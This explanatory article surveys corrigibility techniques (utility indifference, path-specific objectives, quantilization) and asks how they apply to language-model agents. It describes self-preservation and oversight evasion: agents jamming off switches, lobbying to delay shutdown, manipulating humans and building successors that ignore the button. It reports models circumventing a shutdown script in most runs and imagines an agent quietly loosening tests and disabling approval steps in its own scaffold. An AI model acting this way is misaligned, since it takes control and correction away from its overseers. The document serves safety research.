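# Utility Indifference, Impact Penalties and Quantilization When an AI Agent Has No Explicit Objective or World Model

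## The agent these techniques were designed for, and the agents now in use

Corrigibility is an AI agent's disposition to accept or assist correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. An agent is any system that chooses actions towards some end, such as playing a board game or maintaining a company's software. Over the past decade or so, researchers have proposed several techniques for building corrigible agents, or for limiting the damage an agent can do before somebody corrects it. Four of the best known are utility indifference, path-specific objectives, attainable utility preservation and quantilization. The mathematics behind each one assumes that an engineer has access to certain numbers, such as how much the agent values an outcome or how likely it thinks that outcome is. Most of the agents now in use run on language models, which are large neural networks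 trained as a whole, and nobody can simply read those numbers off from the network. It is not yet known how much of the four techniques can be applied to such agents.

### What a corrigible agent does, and why most goals work against it

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set four requirements for such an agent. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair a safety measure, such as a shutdown button, if it breaks, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must also be corrigible.

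None of this is hard with a simple machine. It becomes hard once an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the button, or building a successor that has no button. An agent with almost any fixed goal has a reason to consider these things, because it can usually achieve more of the goal by staying on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". The agent also has a reason to resist changes to its goal. If it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it will judge the change by the goal it already has, and by that measure the change is a loss. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists self-preservation, goal-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources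 as convergent instrumental goals, meaning aims that serve many different final goals.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gave the argument a mathematical form, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies it to shutdown. The argument is roughly that shutdown leaves the agent in a single state for good, while staying on lets it reach many other states where it could remain. If there are nine such states and all ten are given random values, shutdown has the highest value one time in ten, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up avoids shutdown the other nine times.

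The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people draw too strong a conclusion from this argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will actually pursue it. Money would help with plenty of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because Thorstad has other values too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the same point about survival, since an agent may have several goals at once, and respect for human preferences may be among them. This seems right as an objection to predictions about AI systems in general. It has much less force against an agent built to maximize one fixed function that gives no weight to what humans want, because that agent will resist shutdown whenever resisting scores higher.

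### The explicit agent

The arithmetic fits in one line. The agent chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ runs over the available actions and $o$ over the possible outcomes. The utility function $U$ gives each outcome a number. The world model $P$ gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes action $a$. The "arg max" is a search over the actions that returns the one with the highest expected utility. In the version Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again.

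Take a robot that fetches coffee. Hot coffee is worth 10, lukewarm coffee 9 and no coffee 0. If the robot goes straight to the machine, its world model gives a 30% chance that the owner will switch it off on the way. If it stops to jam the off switch first, the coffee will be lukewarm, but the chance of shutdown falls to 2%.

- Go straight: 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 0 = 7.00
- Jam the switch: 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 0 = 8.82

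The robot jams the switch. Nobody gave it a wish to survive. The 0 for shutdown is just the 0 for no coffee.

An engineer could change the outcome by editing any one of the three parts. If the engineer raises the utility of shutdown from 0 to 8, going straight scores 9.40 and jamming scores 8.98, so the robot goes straight. It also goes straight if the engineer keeps the original utilities but edits the world model to predict no shutdown whatever the robot does, which makes the scores 10 and 9. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) develops this second kind of edit into a general design, including an emergency stop button. The agent works out the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world and then performs that action in the real one.

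The search is open to editing too. Suppose careful people in the robot's position would jam the switch one time in a hundred. Instead of taking the maximum, the robot could rank what such people do by expected utility and draw at random from the best half. Jamming still ranks top, but it makes up only 1 percentage point of that 50, so the robot jams the switch 2% of the time. This is quantilization, a proposal by Jessica Taylor that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Taylor both worked.)

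A modular agent has an objective, a world model and a search, each of which engineers can read or replace separately. An attachment point is a place where a technique can read or change a quantity it needs.

Even with full access, the edits are harder to get right than the coffee robot suggests. Soares and colleagues reject adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button, because the agent would still gain from deception and would now have a reason to search for forms of it that the penalty's definition misses. They wanted an agent that never has that incentive, and set five requirements for a utility function that would achieve this for a shutdown button, but found none that met all five. They also regarded the set-up as a toy model and expected the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning to look nothing like it.

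### Policies, rewards and action values

Much of the later work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the field's standard model, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a)$, a number that training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. The agent's policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

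The action value, or Q-value, is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots \mid s, a\right]$$

The version relevant here assumes that the agent acts as well as possible after that first action. The agent can learn these values without a world model. After each step, it moves its old estimate towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted value of the best action in the new state. An action value therefore combines what will happen with how good it would be, which the explicit agent represents separately as $P$ and $U$.

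For a language model, the state is roughly the text so far and the action is the text it produces next. Few tasks in ordinary conversation come with a natural score, so developers often train a reward model, a separate network that scores the language model's outputs. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which people compare outputs, developers train the reward model to score outputs according to those preferences, and they then train the language model further to produce outputs with high scores.

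### Planning without separate parts

In 2018, Everitt and colleagues described the rational-agent framework as pervasive in the study of artificial intelligence. Practical safety work has since moved to a different kind of system. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on foundation models (large general-purpose networks) that acquire their abilities through gradient descent, and favours measures that developers can easily add to the existing training process.

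Some trained systems have visibly separate parts for prediction and planning. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has an explicit model of its environment and runs a tree search over it, following possible sequences of moves to see where they lead. An end-to-end planner, by contrast, is a network trained as a whole to act well, and any planning, prediction or valuation happens inside the same weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

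Until recently, it was uncertain whether such networks could plan at all. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with no explicit world model that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal activity whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than classifiers given only the board. The predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets, and the network dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers overwrote parts of the plan in the network's activity, the agent's moves changed to match.

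So an agent can have a world model even if no part of it is labelled as one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that any agent that generalizes to long tasks must have learned a model of its world, whatever the training method. But the Sokoban result falls well short of restoring the explicit agent. Bush and colleagues knew the game well enough to guess which concepts to look for, and they recovered a plan but not a utility function that somebody could rewrite.

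### What a language-model agent consists of

A language model on its own produces text and then stops. It becomes an agent only inside software that gives it at least memory between calls and tools to act with (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*). This software is called the scaffold, or "harness". *SIA* (2026) defines the scaffold as everything in the agent that is fixed code and not model weights.

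According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex share the same broad loop. The scaffold calls the model with the conversation so far. If the model's output contains a tool call, such as a file edit or a web search, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead of another tool call.

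Unlike the weights, the scaffold is ordinary code that an engineer can read and change. For example, Gertler and colleagues describe a rule that lets a research agent search and read web pages freely but requires the user's approval before it signs in anywhere or uploads a file. In some agents, the scaffold also runs the search. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven rely mainly on a plain loop of reasoning and acting, while one, Moatless Tools, runs a full tree search over candidate solutions. Many planning functions, however, have moved from the scaffold into the weights. Sang and colleagues trace a shift from agents whose plans came from outside software to "model-native" ones, which learn to plan, use tools and manage memory through reinforcement learning.

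The agent may also be able to alter its scaffold. Gertler and colleagues note that leading coding agents now write parts of their own scaffolds, and imagine one that loosens a test, then gives a new tool permission to write files, then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit might pass as routine maintenance, but together they leave the agent with more authority and fewer checks. The 2015 demand about self-modification was meant to exclude this kind of drift.

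### Rewards are not utilities

Rewards and utilities are both numbers that say how good something is, but they are used at different times. An explicit agent evaluates $U$ whenever it acts, so editing $U$ affects its next decision. A reward is used during training. In group relative policy optimization, a common method, the trainer samples several answers to the same task, scores them, and adjusts the network's weights so that answers scoring above the group average become more likely. After training, the network chooses actions using its weights, without computing the reward, so editing the reward function no longer changes the agent.

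The network may then pursue, if "pursue" is the right word, either the reward or something that was only correlated with it in training. For example, an agent trained to open chests learned to collect keys. This matters for every technique that corrects a utility function. Developers can usually turn the correction into a training reward, but the theorem behind it is about an agent that maximizes the corrected function. It applies to the trained network only to the extent that training has produced such an agent.

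Shutdown tests show that the explicit agent can be a poor description of current AI agents. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiment Thorstad reviews, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. An explicit agent whose $U$ counted only solved problems would have treated such instructions as information about the world and gone on resisting. The network could still be described as having a $U$ that includes obeying the prompt, but that $U$ would be an observer's summary of its behaviour,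 and the network has no place where anyone could write a different one.

### What each technique needs

The table lists what the four techniques require. The entry for path-specific objectives follows *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022).

| Technique | What it must read | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference (Soares and colleagues) | For each action, the expected utility if nobody presses the button and the expected utility if somebody does | The utility function, by adding a correction to the shutdown case |
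| Path-specific objectives (Farquhar and colleagues) | Which part of the world to protect, and an estimate of how that part would develop by default, ideally from a causal model or simulator | The objective, by computing it as if the protected part had followed its default course |
| Attainable utility preservation (Turner and colleagues) | Action values for a set of other goals, both for the action under consideration and for doing nothing; also a world model where effects are delayed | The reward, by subtracting a scaled penalty |
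| Quantilization (MIRI) | A trusted base distribution of actions, and an expected utility by which to rank them | The search, by drawing at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the maximum |

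## Utility indifference: paying the agent exactly what shutdown costs it

Making shutdown worth 8 instead of 0 stopped the coffee robot from jamming its off switch, but 8 worked only because it suited that robot's options. Utility indifference replaces the hand-picked number with a formula. The agent calculates how much utility it would lose in a shutdown and receives exactly that much if the shutdown happens, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing one. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this in a 2010 technical report. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes it as the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem.

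### The three-step model

In the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, the agent takes an action $a_1$, observes $o$, which shows whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a second action $a_2$.

The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal one, $U_N$, describes the task, and they don't fully trust it, which is why they want a button. The shutdown one, $U_S$, rewards shutting down safely. They need to combine the two into a single function $U$ that meets five requirements:

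1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes $U_N$.

The model takes $U_S$ as given, which Soares and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Suppose someone presses the button when the agent is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building would require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days.

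### Why a fixed payoff fails

The simplest combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and gives the agent a fixed utility $c$ for shutting down if somebody does. The coffee robot illustrates the problem with this if we keep its earlier numbers but add a third option, sounding an alarm until the owner loses patience. The alarm raises the chance of shutdown to 90%, and any coffee the robot still fetches will be lukewarm (worth 9 instead of 10).

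- Go straight: 7.00 + 0.30$c$
- Jam the switch: 8.82 + 0.02$c$
- Sound the alarm: 0.90 + 0.90$c$

The robot jams the switch if $c$ is below 6.5 and sounds the alarm if $c$ is above about 10.2. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds in general, even for actions that themselves lose utility. The agent will take any given action that makes a press less likely if the payoff is low enough, and any given action that makes a press more likely if the payoff is high enough. Setting the payoff too high may be the more worrying mistake, because an agent that cannot reach its own button could deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

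The safe range between the two thresholds shrinks as the robot loses less utility by interfering. If jamming the switch or sounding the alarm reduced its utility by only 0.1 instead of 1, $c$ would have to lie between 9.65 and about 10.02. The value 10, the most the robot could get from its normal task, would still be safe. That number is given in a toy example, but in a real deployment the programmers would have to know it before switching the agent on, and it would change over time. An agent that won the lottery would have more to lose from a shutdown, and one that suffered a large loss might start to prefer being shut down. The programmers also cannot wait to choose the payoff until they press the button, because the agent would then have a reason to lobby them about the number, as Holtman (2020) points out in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*.

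### The correction term

Armstrong's idea was to let the agent do the calculation itself. In the version Soares and colleagues analyse, the combined utility function is

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody presses}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses}\end{cases}$$

with the correction

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};a_1]$$

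The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from $U_S$ after a press. Together they make pressing and not pressing the button equally attractive to the agent.

$f$ varies only with the first action, so by the time the agent chooses $a_2$, $f$ is a constant added to every option and doesn't change which option is best. After a press, the agent therefore maximizes $U_S$, which means it shuts down. This is also why the definition isn't circular, even though $f$ depends on what the agent will do in the last step, which depends on $U$, which contains $f$.

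The indifference takes three lines to prove. Let $p$ be the probability of a press after action $a_1$. If somebody presses, the agent expects

$$\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};a_1]+f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};a_1]$$

If nobody presses, it expects $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};a_1]$ by definition. Averaging the two cases gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U;a_1]=p\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};a_1]+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};a_1]=\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};a_1]$$

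Because the probability $p$ cancels out, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a $U_N$-maximizer would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. It will not give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

Here is the coffee robot again, with $U_S$ worth 1 for shutting down:

| Action | Chance of press | Expected $U_N$ if no press | $f$ | Utility after a press | Expected utility |
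|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 30% | 10 | 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 10 |
| Jam the switch | 2% | 9 | 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 9 |
| Sound the alarm | 90% | 9 | 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 9 |

The robot goes straight to the machine. If $U_S$ were worth 1,000 instead of 1, each $f$ would fall by 999 and the last two columns would stay the same. The programmers therefore don't have to balance the two scales by hand.

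### No reason to keep successors shutdownable

The correction meets the first requirement and, on a reasonable reading, the fifth, but it fails the fourth completely. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could write software that safely halts the machines when somebody presses the button, or software that ignores the button and is very slightly quicker to produce.

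Suppose obedient software is worth 100 under $U_N$ and 0 under $U_S$. Software that ignores the button is worth 100.1 under $U_N$ but −1,000 under $U_S$, because the machines would keep digging after a press. For the obedient software, $f$ is 100 − 0 = 100, so the agent expects 0 + 100 = 100 after a press. For the software that ignores the button, $f$ is 100.1 + 1,000 = 1,100.1, so the agent expects −1,000 + 1,100.1 = 100.1. The agent therefore writes the second version. By the theorem, it would do so however small the gain and however large the damage.

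The trouble comes from the minus sign in front of $U_S$. The worse a shutdown would go, the more compensation the agent receives, so the damage cancels out in the agent's total utility. Arbital's entry suggests the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

This is hard to fix because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. A true $U_N$-maximizer would take the extra 0.1, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until somebody presses the button must take it too. The programmers have to decide how much normal utility the agent should give up to keep its successors shutdownable. Letting it give up as much as necessary is a bad answer, because the agent could then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

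### Arranging a press after bad news

The proof also showed that the agent evaluates each action by what it expects given that nobody presses the button. The agent can therefore improve its expectations by choosing when the button gets pressed.

Suppose the agent gets utility 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then means that the coin landed heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. If the coin lands tails, the agent shuts down and $f$ compensates it as if the coin had landed heads. The agent builds the arm because it then gets 10 whichever way the coin lands.

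The same reasoning applies to much less likely prizes, so the agent may take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they fail. If it has no access to the button, it could commit to doing something destructive after a bad result, which would make the programmers press the button. It also has a reason to remove anything that would lead to a press after good news, possibly including the programmers' inclination to press.

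Arbital describes the same fault in a simpler scheme, which gives the normal case a fixed weight of 75% and the shutdown case 25%, regardless of how likely the button is to be pressed. If an asteroid were 99% likely to hit the Earth, the agent would commit to pressing the button if the asteroid struck. It would then act as if this commitment had reduced the chance of a strike to 25%.

Indifference itself seems to make an agent accept some bad gambles. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives an example in which the agent doesn't interfere with the button. An agent that values paperclips and uses the correction above can make a sealed bet on whether somebody will shut it down. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody does and destroys a million if somebody does. The agent accepts the bet even when shutdown is almost certain, because it counts only the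 case in which nobody presses the button.

The bet illustrates a more general proof that no agent can always satisfy two reasonable-sounding conditions without having circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The first condition is that between two actions that leave an event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility. The second is a weak form of indifference to the event: the agent prefers one action to another if it does better both when the event happens and when it doesn't.

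In the example, Northland and Southland are at war, and an agent can place a bet by courier. The courier is such a persuasive pacifist that whichever country he visits has a 90% chance of losing, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. If he goes to Northland, a bet on Southland is worth 0.8 on average and a bet on Northland only 0.1, so good sense favours betting on Southland. But sending that bet to Southland instead saves the fee whoever wins, so indifference to the result favours sending it there. Once the courier is going to Southland, Northland will probably win, so good sense favours betting on Northland. Indifference then favours sending that bet to Northland, where good sense again favours betting on Southland, so the preferences form a circle. Any solution to the shutdown problem therefore has to violate one of these conditions in some cases. Elliott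 Thornley's theorems, discussed later in connection with training, also limit what a solution can look like.

### Setting the button by hand

Soares and colleagues thought that the coin problem might be fixable with counterfactual reasoning, and considered the successor problem harder. They credit another version of Armstrong's with avoiding the successor problem, though it still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. A later variant, causal indifference, deals with both examples. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, attribute it to Jessica Taylor, and Arbital credits Taylor and Chris Olah with a closely related rule. The agent maximizes

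$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})]+\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid do(\text{press})]$$

The $do$ notation comes from the study of causation. It means that the agent sets the button's state directly in its world model and ignores whatever would normally have caused that state. The agent then predicts what would happen if something from outside held the button unpressed, whereas with ordinary conditioning it would infer what the world is probably like if the button turns out to be unpressed.

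With the button held unpressed, the coin still lands tails half the time with or without the arm, so the agent expects a utility of 5 in both cases and gains nothing from the arm. The agent also makes the right choice in the building-site example, because the shutdown utility is now added. The obedient software scores 100 + 0, and the software that ignores the button scores 100.1 − 1,000. The agent prepares for a shutdown without trying to influence whether one happens.

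The sealed bet remains a problem because the promised paperclip counts in the first term, but the million lost paperclips count in neither, since $U_S$ measures only shutdown. Arbital also reports a suspicion that an agent reasoning this way might misbehave because it ignores real correlations between the button and everything else, and so gives the actual world a probability near zero. And the agent has no incentive to make sure the people at the button know what it is doing.

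### Interruptions during learning

In the three-step model, the agent already understands what the button does. A reinforcement learner might instead learn from experience that interruptions reduce its reward, and so avoid them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked which learning methods prevent this.

A delivery robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long route worth 7. The short route passes an operator's desk, where the operator stops the robot half the time, and it then earns nothing. Q-learning values a position by the best action available there, even if the robot was stopped instead. The best action at the desk is to carry on, so the short route keeps its value of 10. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually followed, so the short route's value averages 5 and the robot learns to take the long route.

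Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa so too. They extended the result to an ideal learner that no real computer could run. The change to Sarsa is a form of indifference. As Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, puts the general rule, after an interruption the learner should update as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. (The corrigibility transformation, a more recent proposal, applies a related idea to updates that an agent could refuse.)

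The result applies only to some kinds of agents, though press reports treated it as a general off switch for AI. Arbital explains that these learners are easy to interrupt because they don't foresee interruptions. A Q-learner calculates as if it will always take the best action next, so it doesn't account for being interrupted. Even before its first interruption, an agent with a good enough world model could foresee that a shutdown would reduce its reward. The result also doesn't cover agents that can rewrite their own code.

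### Holtman's utility-preserving design

Holtman returns to agents that plan ahead, and tests the design in a simulated car factory. In each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. Petrol cars earn a reward of 2 each until the public presses a button to end their production, and −2 afterwards, while electric cars always earn 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after the sixth step. The agent can also build 9 petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for delay. When each round of lobbying delays the press by two steps, the agent keeps putting it off for the factory's entire 25-step life.

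Holtman's correction pays the agent once, just after the press:

$$f_c(x)=V_N(x)-V_S(x)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world at that moment, and $V_N$ and $V_S$ are the total future rewards an agent could expect from there under the normal and the shutdown reward functions. With this correction, the agent never lobbied at any of the lobbying strengths shown. It built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric.

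The two corrections handle the coin problem differently because they are calculated at different points. Soares and colleagues' correction is calculated from before the coin toss and counts only the futures without a press. Holtman's is calculated from the state after the toss, so a bad result stays bad. In one simulation, the agent could gamble on producing 20 cars or none in a single step, with an arm that pressed the button if it lost. Under the older correction, the agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. Under Holtman's, it refused until the chance reached 50%, the break-even point. Once the odds were good enough, it still took the gamble with the arm attached, because an indifferent agent has no reason to avoid causing a press if it loses nothing by doing so.

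Indifference in general has this weakness, because very small side benefits can change what the agent does. The simulated agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it cut one step's production by 1%, but interfered when doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman proposes building the button so that tampering with it always uses up resources. For instance, the agent could run on its normal reward function only while it keeps receiving signed messages from a human-run control centre. To fake those messages, it would have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

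Holtman makes two changes to handle successors. In the three-step model, the utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman first puts the reward function inside the modelled world, and proves that the agent then has a reason to protect the part that governs shutdown, as long as a press is possible. This doesn't make the agent look after the equipment it would need after a press, so the second change adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever the value achievable under the shutdown reward function falls below a set minimum. With that penalty, an agent that could build a second petrol-car line chose one with a stop signal over an equally expensive one without.

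Holtman concludes that the final design meets all five requirements, plus a sixth about keeping shutdown equipment in working order. Holtman proves part of this as a theorem. Under stated conditions, the agent acts exactly like a normal agent before the button press and exactly like a shutdown agent after it. The main condition is that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact. The claim about sub-agents has weaker support. The penalty does not stop the agent from building an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward function counts finished cars. Holtman relies on the expectation that a capable agent in an unpredictable world would have an incentive to keep control of its sub-agents anyway.

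The simulations turned up other costs:

- The agent invests as if nobody will ever press the button. One step before the press, it gave up production to install an upgrade for petrol cars that it never used.
- It can take bribes. Offered six extra petrol cars to remove its own correction term, it accepted. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the price to 5,006 cars.
- It can sabotage a situation that exists only in its own calculations. The correction subtracts $V_S$, the reward an agent running purely on the shutdown function would get. If the agent can build a device that detects such an agent and slows its production, then $V_S$ falls and the compensation rises. Holtman's improved version removes this opening by changing how the agent computes the two values.

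### What indifference guarantees about human control

All of this concerns the agent's incentives, and an agent can be indifferent to the button while the person in charge of it is misinformed. Carey and Everitt therefore define success in terms of the agent and the human together. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it satisfies three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requested a shutdown, the agent and all its sub-agents would certainly shut down.
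- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would expect to be better off with the agent switched off.
- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off on average than a neutral baseline. This stops the agent from protecting itself by becoming indispensable.

An agent that meets all three conditions is never harmful on average. Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance together are necessary and sufficient to keep the human in control if the human's values or behaviour change, provided that the human stays vigilant.

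Utility indifference gives only a weak version of this. A weakly instructable agent obeys every request that actually arises under its policy, but nothing is guaranteed about requests that never arise. And even the weak version needs four assumptions:

1. Every first move that is best for the normal task, given no shutdown request, leaves the human vigilant.
2. After any such move, the agent can still obey a request, and so can its sub-agents.
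3. Whatever the agent does, the human might request a shutdown and might not.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting it down leaves the human no worse off than the baseline.

The first two assumptions matter most. The building site example violates the second, because the agent's best first move there is to write software that ignores the button. Carey and Everitt violate the first with an example in which manipulating the human increases the agent's normal reward. The human wants a shutdown half the time, but may fail to ask for one after being manipulated. The indifferent agent manipulates the human to get the extra reward, not to influence the button, and then obeys whatever the human says. The human's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

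Causal indifference does better in theory. It gives full shutdown instructability if its best policies are cautious and keep the human vigilant, and at least one obedient policy exists. So it doesn't require obedience to hold after every profitable first move. But it still assumes vigilance and fails the manipulation example in the same way.

Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that imposes obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints, so it succeeds whenever some policy satisfies all three. But whether a human is vigilant depends on what is actually good for that human. An engineer who could specify that could have the agent maximize it directly, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

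### Uncertainty about human goals

A rival approach gives the agent a reason to allow shutdown instead of compensating it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) considers a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values. If the human reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the robot's plan is bad, so the robot expects to do better by allowing the shutdown. This works only if the robot's uncertainty covers whatever has gone wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a counterexample in which a programming mistake flips a sign in the robot's reward function 10% of the time. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework for robots that learn a human's goals in this way.) In half of those cases, the robot assigns a value of 54 to an action whose true value to the human is −50,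 and no instruction changes its decision, because both of the goals it thinks the human might have favour the action. These cases contribute −2.5 to the human's average result, which outweighs the gains from the rest, which are never above 2. Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown commands restores a positive average of 0.9, until the robot finds a way to avoid the place where it can receive them. Carey argues for a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors, along with some incentive for the robot to keep it. Indifference was meant to supply that incentive, but a simple form of it failed in Carey's example as soon as avoiding the button slightly benefited the robot.

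### What the correction term requires

To compute $f$ and add it to an agent's utility, an engineer needs three things:

- Both utility functions, in a form that gives numbers for outcomes that haven't happened yet. $U_N$ must be the function the agent really acts on, because compensation in any other currency would leave its incentives in place. $U_S$ has to say what a safe shutdown is, including for anything the agent has built.
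- The agent's own conditional forecasts. For every action it considers, the agent must estimate $U_N$ given no press and $U_S$ given a press. If it is certain that somebody will press, the first estimate has no defined value. Holtman's simulated agent ran into this routinely, because it could predict the press exactly. And if an agent could inflate its own forecasts of $U_N$, it could inflate its compensation.
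- A recognizable button event. The formula switches from one utility function to the other at a definite point, so the agent must be able to sort every possible observation into "press" or "no press", both when it happens and when planning ahead. A physical button makes that easy. An operator who types "maybe hold off on that for now" does not.

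## Path-specific objectives: ignoring what an action gains through a protected part of the world

Utility indifference protects one event, the press of a button. An agent can also have reasons to interfere with other things, such as the opinions of the people it serves or the program that calculates its reward. A path-specific objective lets designers protect parts of the world like these. The agent may still affect a protected part, but nothing it gains by doing so counts towards its objective. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalized an early version of the idea, which came from Chris Olah, and noted its resemblance to utility indifference. Farquhar and colleagues extended it to agents that act over many steps.

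### Which variables an agent has a reason to control

The method uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decision problems. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its utility and circles for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the test results, so the lecturer has a reason to control attendance. Student illness also affects the results, but the decision has no effect on it.

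Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one over a variable $X$ if, under every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}\mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{observations}]$$

Here $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had after $d$, while everything else still followed from the decision the agent actually made. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if some path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Without such a path, the incentive is impossible whatever the probabilities and utilities are. Finding a path shows only that the incentive is possible, not whether it exists or how strong it is.

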